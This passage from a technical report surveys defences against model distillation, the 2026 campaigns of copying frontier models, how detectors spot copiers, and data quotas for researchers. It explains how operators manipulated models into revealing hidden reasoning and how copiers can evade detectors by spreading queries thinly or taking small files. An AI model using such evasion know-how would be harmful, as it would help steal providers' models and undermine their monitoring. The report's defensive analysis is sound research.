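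Encoders also perform an easier task than chat models. An encoder processes each input once and returns one vector, whereas a chat model may write thousands of tokens, and its mistakes can build up. The student models in these experiments were small too, with at most a few hundred million parameters.

The advantage of embeddings over labels is also a poor guide to how much hidden states would help someone copy a chat model. A CIFAR-10 label picks one of ten classes, while a written reply contains hundreds of choices among many thousands of tokens, so a copier already gets much more from text than from labels. Full logits would reveal even more, including nearly everything in the final hidden state, so going from labels to embeddings is most like going from text to full logits. Embedding services don't return their models' middle layers, so these thefts can't be used to measure how much a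 copier with full logits would gain from seeing the middle layers.

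## Defences that make a teacher hard to learn from

A company that sells access to a model has to give customers the outputs they pay for, but it can try to alter those outputs so that a student model learns less from them while honest users lose little. Researchers call this antidistillation. Most published methods change the teacher's probabilities or its text, and a few change the vectors inside the model or the embeddings it returns.

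### Undistillable image classifiers

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, trained image classifiers that give the right answer but misleading probabilities for the wrong ones. In the earlier example, such a "nasty teacher" would still rank "mat" first but might rate "moon" above "sofa". Training starts from an ordinary network, A, which stays frozen, and minimises

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} - \omega\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}(p_T\,\Vert\,p_A)$$

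The first term keeps the nasty teacher accurate. The second rewards it for moving its softened probabilities, p_T, away from those of the ordinary network (τ is the temperature and ω a weight). On CIFAR-100, the nasty teacher scored 77.42% and its ordinary counterpart 77.44%, so honest users lost almost nothing. The students, which also trained on the correct labels, did much worse:

| Student | Labels alone | Labels and ordinary teacher | Labels and nasty teacher |
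| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 77.44% | 79.03% | 74.81% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17% | 74.24% | 64.49% |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.12% | 73.11% | 3.45% |

A copier with correct labels could ignore the teacher and get 69.12% instead of 3.45%. For that copier, the defence takes away only the 4 points that an ordinary teacher would have added, rather than 70.

Later work cast doubt on this protection. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, increased what students learned from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63%. Researchers have nevertheless applied the idea to language models. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes undistillable versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B whose test scores stayed close to those of the originals.

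### Antidistillation sampling

Misleading probabilities don't protect a teacher if the copier sees only text. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes which tokens the teacher picks, favouring those that would make a student worse if it trained on them.

The company doesn't know what student the copier will use, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. Testing every possible next token by actually training the stand-in on it would take far too long. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut:

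1. Calculate, once, the direction in which to change the stand-in's weights so that it gets worse at some task, such as a set of maths problems.
2. Save a second copy of the stand-in, moved a small step ε in that direction.
3. At each position, compare the two copies' probabilities for every possible next token. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token would push a student towards the worsened copy.

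The teacher then samples from

$$p(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\ln p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right), \qquad \Delta(x) = \frac{\ln p_{\text{worse}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{stand-in}}(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

where λ sets the strength. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "then" 0.4, with τ = 1. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "then", the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. The teacher now usually picks its second choice, which is still a reasonable word. With a much larger λ, it would pick words that make no sense.

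They used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in and a Llama model as the student, so the protection had to carry over from one model family to another. With the teacher still at 70% accuracy, the student did worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's text. Getting the same effect by simply raising the temperature reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the method lowers student accuracy by about 40% for a 20% fall in the teacher's, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

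A 20% fall is a large loss for paying customers, and it doesn't include the damage to the reasoning they read, which a test that scores only final answers would miss. In one published example, the teacher has to work out a painter's sales. It repeats the word "fiber", outputs an apology for not being designed to help with sales calculations, and then gets the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this "anti-distillation hacking" and reports that the defended teacher sometimes switches language in the middle of an English problem.

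### Changing the output layer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the teacher instead of adjusting each choice as it writes. They retrain only the output matrix and freeze everything below it. For each token, the loss is in effect

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,m\,\text{KL}(p_T\,\Vert\,p_{\text{stand-in}})$$

with m equal to 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the final answer. The teacher learns to reason in ways that a typical small model would find unlikely while still reaching the correct answer. This took 100 training steps.

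The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after training the defence on GSM8K. The teacher is the same 7-billion-parameter model that Savani and colleagues used.

| Test | Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B student | Gemma-3-1B student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC (science questions) | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
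| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The defence had a large effect even on subjects it wasn't trained for. But the paper defines the "original student" inconsistently, once as a student that never saw the teacher and once as a student distilled from the undefended teacher. Under the first definition, the table shows that copying the defended teacher made the student worse. Under the second, part of each drop may only be the missed benefit of learning from an undefended teacher.

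The defence is sensitive to its strength setting, λ. At a third of the default λ, students' performance fell only modestly, while at about three times the default, both teacher and student performance fell to nearly zero. The defence also makes the teacher's output harder for honest users to read. In an example that Li and colleagues count as a success, the output contains more self-doubt and rechecking than necessary. In a rarer failure, it mixes languages and includes stray words.

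For services that return logits as well as text, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, leave the teacher frozen and multiply its logits by a learned matrix:

$$z' = (I + AB)\,z$$

For Llama 3's vocabulary, an unrestricted matrix would have over 16 billion entries. A has only 32 columns and B only 32 rows, so together they have about 8.2 million. Training balances two aims. The altered logits should still predict the correct next token, and the gradient they give a stand-in student should point away from the one the original logits would give. By the end of training, the two gradients were about 102 degrees apart.

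On MATH, the teacher's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. The students are smaller Qwen2.5 models that trained on reference solutions, and in the last two columns on the teacher's logits too:

| Student | Solutions only | With original logits | With altered logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| 1.5B | 31.8% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| 0.5B | 20.8% | 23.4% | 18.4% |

All three students did worse than they would have without the teacher. However, the original logits had added only 1.4 to 2.6 points, so the defence had little benefit to remove. On GSM8K, where logits helped the 3B student more, the defence worked less well. That student scored 68.4% without the teacher, 73.1% with the original logits and 71.7% with the altered ones, so it kept about 70% of the benefit.

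The theory behind the method also doesn't guarantee that it removes information. Fang and colleagues prove only that multiplying the logits by a matrix can't increase the information they carry about the input beyond what the correct next token provides. If the matrix is invertible, as I + AB normally is, the altered logits carry exactly as much information as the originals. The defence then makes the information harder for an ordinary student to use, but doesn't remove it.

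### Editing the finished reasoning

A company can also let the teacher reason normally and edit the text before the customer sees it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TARS, that does this by deleting sentences. TARS looks for "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning. It scores each sentence by how much attention it gets from attention heads that repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences. It deletes expressions of doubt first ("Wait, I made a mistake"), then plans and self-checks, and keeps the statement of the problem and the final answer.

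A test of whether students pick up these anchors compared how teacher and student ranked the sentences in 128 pieces of reasoning on MATH. The correlation between their rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after. Most of the agreement existed before distillation, which suggests that the anchors reflect how language models generally read such text more than anything specific to this teacher.

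TARS can't change the teacher's accuracy, because it starts editing the reasoning after the teacher has produced its answer. The edits do lower the quality of the reasoning, as rated by a language model. On MATH, the original reasoning scored 4.62 out of 5, the version with up to 5 sentences removed scored 4.34, and the version with up to 30 removed scored 2.56. On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter, the score fell from 4.89 to 3.12 after at most 10 deletions.

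Student accuracy generally fell further as TARS removed more sentences, but not in every test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, students lost no accuracy, although the judge's rating of the reasoning fell from 4.42 to 1.96. The company would have given its customers worse reasoning there for no benefit. The smallest Llama student also lost little accuracy on MATH, perhaps because it was already so weak.

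A provider can rewrite a model's reasoning traces instead of deleting them. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that its rewritten traces impaired students of up to 32 billion parameters, and notes that earlier studies had shown defences working only on students below 4 billion. Student size matters because a company copying a frontier model would use a student much larger than 4 billion parameters.

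Cruder forms of editing are already in use. OpenAI and Anthropic show their customers summaries of their models' reasoning, though Hartman and colleagues object that summaries can introduce errors and leave out key steps. Libon and colleagues note that the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained a mechanism that adds fake tool definitions to some prompts.

### Steering the hidden states of suspected copiers

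All these methods degrade the output for everyone or impose their costs on everyone. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, propose altering the output only for users whom a detector has flagged. For a flagged user, the software adds a vector to the teacher's hidden states while it writes:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

Here v̂ is a vector of length one that represents a style of writing. Its direction is the average difference between the teacher's hidden states when it answers 200 questions in that style and when it answers them normally. Multiplying by the length of h keeps the push in proportion to h at every layer. The four styles are informal thinking aloud, an irrelevant digression, a wrong start followed by a correction, and dense jargon. The software switches between them from one request to the next.

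With Gemma-3-12B as the teacher, this lowered the accuracy of three students by about 9 to 11% on GSM8K. On MATH, two of them lost 10 to 12% and the third lost 5.7%. A stronger student, Qwen3-8B, lost 6 to 7% on the two tests. The digressions alone lowered one student's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 32%, yet the teacher was more accurate on that test with digressions than with any of the other styles. The effects were much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

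Ngo and Chattopadhyay also ran the two best-known alternatives on the same teacher. The last two rows of the table come from a test on 20 GSM8K problems.

| | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Stylistic steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies stuck in a loop | – | 10.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Replies without a final answer | – | 19.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 247 | 512 | 1,465 | 314 |
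| Total time in seconds | 200 | 719 | 1,107 | 236 |

Steering damages the replies far less than DOGe does, but the comparison may be unfair because it used DOGe at λ = 0.0001, the setting at which Li and colleagues' own teacher collapsed.

The weak point of stylistic steering is the detector, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume exists but did not build. When they steered half of the replies in the training data, the student did about as well as with no defence. The effect became pronounced when they steered 75%. A detector that missed half of a copier's queries would therefore provide almost no protection, and honest customers flagged by mistake would get digressive replies.

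### How to test a defence

Most early tests assumed a passive copier, who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Copiers who adapt to a defence have since weakened several of these methods, including antidistillation sampling. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim of protection means little unless it specifies the copier's query budget and two other things:

- the data budget, or how many different prompts the copier has
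- the interface profile, which covers what the service accepts, how it processes replies, and what it returns besides text

They suggest basing the query budget on what honest users need. If a defence makes the teacher give more wrong answers, honest users will ask again, so a test should let the copier ask again too. They also want researchers to test each defence against several kinds of copier and repeat the tests whenever the interface changes. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) add in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a defence can look stronger right after distillation than after the copier has trained the student further.

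Papers even disagree about how much accuracy the teacher loses. Libon and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy on GSM8K at strengths up to 0.107. Hartman and colleagues measured 38.6% at a strength of 0.08, with the same teacher and the same stand-in. Some difference in set-up must explain the gap, and until someone finds it, neither figure is a reliable guide to how much accuracy customers would lose.

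A fair test should also report how well the student does without the teacher, with the undefended teacher and with the defended one, as Ma and colleagues and Fang and colleagues do. Without the no-teacher result, nobody can tell whether the defence removed the benefit of copying or only reduced it.

### Noise and rounding on embeddings

Embedding services need different defences because they sell the vectors themselves. Liu and colleagues adapted three defences from work on classifiers. If the true embedding is (0.42, −0.07, 0.31), the service could keep only the largest entries, giving (0.42, 0, 0.31), or round them all, giving (0.4, −0.1, 0.3). It could also add a small change designed to mislead a student model. Honest customers build their search engines and classifiers on the same altered vectors, so these defences can make their products worse too.

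Plain random noise is a particularly poor choice. If the noise ξ has a mean of zero and a variance of σ² in each of d entries, the student's expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_S - (h_T+\xi)\rVert^2 = \lVert h_S - h_T\rVert^2 + d\sigma^2$$

The last term is the same for every student, so the best-fitting student is still the one that matches the clean embeddings. With noise, the copier only needs more examples to find it, but a customer who looks up one document gets the full error in its vector.

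*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) describes a defence that aims to degrade embeddings mainly for copiers. It sorts embeddings into buckets so that similar vectors usually land in the same one, then adds more noise to a user's embeddings as they occupy more buckets. Someone building a classifier for traffic signs occupies few, while someone copying the whole encoder needs varied inputs and occupies many. The paper reports that legitimate users' results don't suffer, but a customer with an unusually broad collection of documents could look much like a copier. A copier who wanted only one narrow ability would get nearly clean vectors.

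### A secret rotation for each user

*Bucks for Buckets* also transforms each user's embeddings differently, to stop copiers from spreading their queries over several accounts. The simplest example is a rotation, which leaves the embeddings just as useful to honest users. Suppose a document has the embedding (3, 4) and a search query has the embedding (4, 3), so their dot product is 24. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and their dot product is still 24. All lengths, distances and angles stay the same, so searches return the same results.

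For the same reason, a rotation doesn't protect against a copier with one account. Suppose a learned map W takes the student's states to the teacher's original embeddings with some error. If the service applies a secret rotation Q, the map WQ does exactly as well:

$$\lVert h_S(WQ) - h_TQ\rVert = \lVert (h_SW - h_T)Q\rVert = \lVert h_SW - h_T\rVert$$

Training finds WQ as easily as it would have found W, and the copier never needs to know Q.

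Rotation makes it harder for a copier to combine embeddings from two accounts. The embeddings are in different coordinates, so the copier has to align them before training on both. *Bucks for Buckets* reports that this takes extra queries and computation, and that the stolen encoder is still worse. A copy made through one account would also be useless for searching a collection embedded through another. Rotating a chat model's hidden states has the same limit, because the copier can still use each stolen batch on its own.

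### Watermarks

A watermark leaves a trace that the owner can later look for in a suspected copy, but it isn't meant to stop a student from learning. A typical embedding watermark slightly shifts the embeddings of texts that contain secret trigger words towards a secret vector. A student trained on these embeddings learns the same shift, so the owner can send trigger words to a suspected service and check for it. Li and colleagues stress that this only identifies copying after the fact. It may still deter a company that has to sell its model openly, but not someone who plans to use the copy in private.

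### If the hidden states leaked

The next table shows what each defence does to the teacher's hidden states when the text is held fixed. Its entries are inferred from how the defences work, because nobody appears to have trained a student on a defended teacher's hidden states.

| Defence | What it alters | Hidden states for a given text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nasty teacher | Probabilities, through retraining | Apparently close to normal |
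| Antidistillation sampling | Choice of tokens | Unchanged |
| DOGe | Output matrix | Unchanged |
| Logit transformation | Logits | Unchanged |
| TARS and rewriting | Finished text | Unchanged |
| Embedding noise, rounding and rotation | The returned vector | Unchanged inside the model |
| Stylistic steering | Hidden states, for flagged users | Shifted in the upper layers |

The entry for nasty teachers is the least certain. Ma and colleagues plotted the features just before the last layer and found that they looked normal, although the logits had shifted a lot. They concluded that training had mainly changed the final layer, but small differences in the features may not be visible in such a plot.

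With antidistillation sampling, a thief who had the final hidden states and the output matrix could calculate the teacher's unaltered probabilities at every position. The text would still contain odd words, so some of those probabilities would be for continuations of nonsensical text. With TARS, hidden states saved while the teacher was writing would include those for sentences the customer never saw.

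DOGe and the logit transformation would still give some protection if hidden states were stolen. Both amount to replacing the output matrix, since multiplying the logits by a matrix has the same effect as multiplying the output matrix by it. A thief who worked out the output matrix from stolen hidden states and the service's logits would get the defended version and its misleading predictions. The layers below would be unaltered, but Han's experiments showed that a student that matches hidden states still needs something to teach it the right outputs. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could also use DOGe on a model before releasing its weights, but anyone who downloaded the model could read the unaltered hidden states in every layer.

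Only stylistic steering changes the hidden states, and the change is small. Its strongest push is a tenth of the state's length, which turns the state by at most 6 degrees, although later layers may amplify the change. It starts no lower than layer 12 of 48 and lasts for at most the first 150 tokens of a reply. It also depends on a detector that monitors customers' queries, and someone taking hidden states from the company's own servers wouldn't need to send any queries.

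## How much data activation-level copying would move, and whether it would be noticed

Someone who takes hidden states from a company's servers has to move far more data than someone who saves the model's replies, because a token's hidden state takes up thousands of bytes and its text only a few.

The table shows the totals for 10 billion tokens, half as many as the main Low-Rank Clone student trained on. The teacher is assumed to have the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per hidden state and 128,256 possible tokens. Each hidden-state number takes 2 bytes and each token ID takes 4. Each top-128 logit or SAE feature takes 6, because its value is stored with the ID of its token or feature. The last column shows how long the data would take to send at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection.

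| What the copier takes | Bytes per token | Total | Time to send |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, as token numbers | 4 | 40 GB | 5 minutes |
| 100 active SAE features | 600 | 6 TB | 13 hours |
| The 128 highest logits | 768 | 7.7 TB | 17 hours |
| Hidden states from one layer | 16,384 | 164 TB | 15 days |
| Hidden states from five layers | 81,920 | 819 TB | 76 days |
| All the logits | 256,512 | 2,565 TB | 8 months |
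| Hidden states from all 80 layers | 1.3 million | 13,100 TB | 3 years |

A copier could store the final normalised hidden states and one 2 GB copy of the output matrix instead of all the logits. Together they contain the same information in a sixteenth of the space.

The weights are much smaller than most of these files. At 2 bytes per number, Llama 3 70B takes up about 140 GB, while one layer's hidden states for 10 billion tokens take up 164 TB, over 1,000 times as much. Even a trillion-parameter model would take up only 2 TB. A thief who could reach the weights and move 164 TB unnoticed would do better to take the weights. Stealing hidden states makes more sense for someone who can't reach the weights or who wants far fewer tokens.

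Text is also a better use of limited bandwidth. One hidden state takes up as much space as 4,096 tokens of text, so sending it would be worthwhile only if it made its token thousands of times more useful. In the Low-Rank Clone experiment, matching activations roughly halved the number of tokens needed.

### How far the files can shrink

A real archive gives a check on these figures. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) recorded hidden states from 11 language models as they worked on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. The archive takes up about 3 TB, even though it keeps only five layers and every tenth token.

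Each state contains between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. The archive holds one in ten generated tokens, so at 2 bytes per number, 3 TB would cover about 650 million generated tokens. Each model attempted each problem at least five times, so the average attempt would be roughly 5,000 to 8,000 tokens. That is plausible for models that reason at length, so the table's arithmetic seems about right.

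Copiers could shrink the files in several ways:

| Method, for one layer and 10 billion tokens | Total |
| --- | --- |
| Keep everything at 16 bits | 164 TB |
| Round each number to 4 bits | 41 TB |
| Keep every tenth token | 16 TB |
| Keep the 1,024 directions that vary most, at 8 bits | 10 TB |
| Round to 4 bits and keep every tenth token | 4 TB |

Each of these methods discards information. Directions that vary little can still strongly affect the output, and a student trained on every tenth hidden state gets a tenth as many targets. No one seems to have measured how much a student would lose from such compression. Lossless file compression wouldn't shrink the data much, because the last digits of the numbers in a hidden state look almost random.

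Copying activations for fewer tokens saves the most space. One layer's hidden states for a million tokens fit in 16 GB, which is small enough to store on a phone.

### The campaigns of 2026

The copying campaigns that US companies have described all used text. In a February 2026 memo to US lawmakers, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Later in February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

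The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out in September, are much larger:

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
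| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges average 2,000 tokens each, they come to about 300 billion tokens, or 1.2 TB of text. One layer's hidden states for the same tokens would take up about 5,000 TB.

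Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research on model design.

The campaigns increasingly targeted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic tested how much this reasoning helps by training student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to the journalist 许超's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026). OpenAI ran a similar experiment, and students that learned from exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).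 Raw reasoning takes up only 4 bytes per token, so stealing it requires moving much less data than stealing hidden states.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes how operators manipulated its models into writing out this reasoning, which the company normally keeps encrypted. They did not break the encryption or get into a database. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed the activity on July 1 and shut it down on July 28, by which time it involved 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. It attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but has published no evidence for this.

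The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

Some details in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These errors make the advisory less reliable on exactly what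 each company took, but they don't disprove the main accusation.

### Replies, and doubts about how much it helped

None of the accused companies appears to have answered the charges in detail. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but reported no reply. The Chinese government has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. That threat doesn't address whether the campaigns took place.

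It is clearer that the campaigns happened than how much they helped. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement". Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, making the weaker claim that it is "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. Neither he nor the agencies give a number, and there seems to be no independent estimate.

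Commentators also disagree about whether any gains will last. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The think tank CNAS (2026), by contrast, argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of US models they distill, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research.

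The volumes alone don't show how much distillation contributed. On the assumption above, Alibaba's 300 billion tokens are less than 2% of the 18 trillion used to train some of its earlier Qwen2.5 models. But teaching a model to reason can take much less data than teaching it language in general. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to turn existing Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models, and Alibaba's campaign collected almost 190 times as many exchanges. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of that 800,000.

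Anthropic also reports that distillation gave large gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This is useful evidence, but Anthropic has an interest in showing large gains, since in February it used the campaigns to argue for US export controls on chips. The direct test would be to train a model with and without the collected exchanges, which only the accused companies could do with their own training data.

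### What detectors look for

A single request rarely gives a copier away. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body, points out that the prompts people use to extract reasoning also have harmless uses. A teacher may want a model to show its working, for example. Defenders therefore look for patterns across many requests and accounts:

- **Content.** Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts on a few subjects that are valuable for training. It also has classifiers for attempts to extract reasoning.
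- **Links between accounts.** Shared payment methods, related network addresses and synchronised traffic suggest that one organisation is behind many accounts.
- **Usage.** The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and for subscriptions with the traffic of a large company.
- **Records from elsewhere.** A campaign split between several AI companies and cloud providers may be visible only when they compare notes.

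A calculation shows why the links matter so much. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, and its classifier catches 95% of extraction attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests. (Anthropic's classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to 许超.) Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak. The classifier would catch about 2.85 million of those and wrongly flag about a million honest requests, so about three-quarters of its flags would be correct.

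OpenAI's July case was much smaller, with 16,000 matching prompts over two days. The classifier would catch about 7,600 of them a day among the same million false alarms, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. The prompts came from 4,000 users, an average of four each, so no account would have stood out by volume. Moonshot's forwarded requests were spread almost as thinly, with 5,380 accounts each sending fewer than six a day over one ten-day period.

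For this reason, companies try to remove whole networks at once. OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元, but the networks recover quickly. Anthropic found one proxy service, which resells access to Claude, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. The service mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

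Resold conversations are even harder to detect. Some proxy services save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to AI companies, and Anthropic found purchased transcripts in the training data of the Chinese company SenseTime. The customers were using the model normally, so their prompts contain no sign of copying. Martindale says such purchases are hard to detect even if direct attacks are easy to stop.

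Anthropic and OpenAI both report progress against direct extraction. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. That data is measured in reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies' results are for methods they know about. Anthropic's figure also depends on recognising distillers' traffic, so it leaves out any campaign the company failed to notice.

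The defences have drawbacks. Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, according to 许超, and some developers have had to update their software because new accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning often shows the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, presents the same restrictions as a safety measure, since copies can lack the original's safeguards.

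The agencies also recommend subtly altering replies to suspected copiers. Like stylistic steering, this would need a very good detector. The agencies note that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to spot such countermeasures.

### A public service and a small group of researchers

Companies publish very little about how they log access to hidden states by staff and outside assessors, so the comparison below is based on how the two settings work, and there are no known cases to test it against.

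| | Public service | Vetted researchers with logged access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identities | Millions, many of them unverified | Perhaps a few dozen, known by name |
| Replacing a banned identity | Cheap and quick | Very difficult |
| Ordinary use | Mostly conversations, coding and business tasks | Experiments, often with odd or repetitive prompts |
| Easiest to notice | Coordinated accounts and repeated prompts | Large transfers |
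| Hardest to notice | A few prompts from each of many accounts, and resold conversations | Small files that someone has chosen carefully |

Detectors built to catch distillation on a public service would work badly on researchers. Sending a model the same prompt thousands of times with small changes is a normal interpretability experiment, but it looks just like distillation. A log of who requested which layers, for which prompts, and how much data left the company's systems would be more useful. The log would cover only a few dozen people, so someone could read the unusual entries and ask about them.

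Calling someone a researcher doesn't provide this protection unless they have been vetted. Anthropic lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up programmes among the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts, and has tightened its checks on all three.

A 164 TB transfer would stand out in almost any research group, since it is about 55 times the size of the 3 TB archive that Gjølbye and colleagues collected. But under a limit that allowed 3 TB, someone could also copy the hidden states from one layer of the teacher in the first table for 183 million tokens, or for twice as many if the values were rounded to 8 bits.

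Some valuable files are much smaller. An SAE dictionary with 65,536 features for that teacher is about 2 GB. Ten thousand pieces of raw reasoning of 20,000 tokens each take up 800 MB. A direction in the hidden states that detects some property is 16 KB, and a description of how the company trained the model might be even smaller. The last two are too small for any size limit to catch, so protecting them depends on restricting who can see them.

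### What a modest research quota could support

If each researcher may take 100 GB a month out of the company's systems, that is enough to hold one layer's hidden states for about 6.1 million tokens. The next table compares this with the amounts of text used in the experiments described earlier. Its sizes assume the same teacher, with 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, although most of the real teachers were narrower.

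| Experiment | Tokens | Hidden states from one layer | Time at 100 GB a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting a linear map for a student with 1,152 numbers per state | 115,200 | 1.9 GB | Under a day |
| One pass through 14,000 instructions with answers | 7 million | 115 GB | 5 weeks |
| Training a small student on limited text | 262 million | 4.3 TB | 4 years |
| A short retraining run for Minitron | 1.8 billion | 29 TB | 25 years |
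| Rebuilding Phi-1.5 with new attention layers | 5 billion | 82 TB | 68 years |
| The main Low-Rank Clone student | 20 billion | 328 TB | 270 years |

The quota would cover the two smallest experiments. The first would let a copier align the two models' coordinates, which doesn't transfer any ability. The second is about the scale at which hidden states raised students' instruction-following scores by one to three points. The students in the last three rows also started from their teachers' weights, which the researcher would not have.

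If hidden states double the value of each token, as they roughly did for Low-Rank Clone, a month's quota is worth about 12 million tokens of ordinary text. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected that much in about three minutes, if its exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens. Even if hidden states made each token 100 times as useful, the campaign would have matched a month's quota in about two and a half hours at that rate.

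But the same 100 GB would hold 25 billion tokens of text, including raw reasoning that customers can't get. A company that limits only the size of transfers would therefore leave its text almost unprotected. It would also need to limit how many tokens each researcher can have the model process. With a limit of 10 million tokens a month, a researcher could collect about 2,000 reasoning samples of 5,000 tokens each month, or 1/400 of the number DeepSeek used to train its distilled reasoning models.

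That could still be enough to copy a narrow capability. The letter-counting experiment used only 11,000 answers, or 2.2 million tokens if each answer were 200 tokens long, although its student and teacher shared a base model.

A limit of 100 GB a month would be restrictive for honest researchers if they had to copy their data off the company's machines, since the 3 TB archive would take two and a half years. They could instead analyse hidden states on those machines and take out only the results, such as charts and simple classifiers, which fit easily into 1 GB. One gigabyte would hold one layer's hidden states for only about 61,000 tokens, roughly half the number needed for the linear map.
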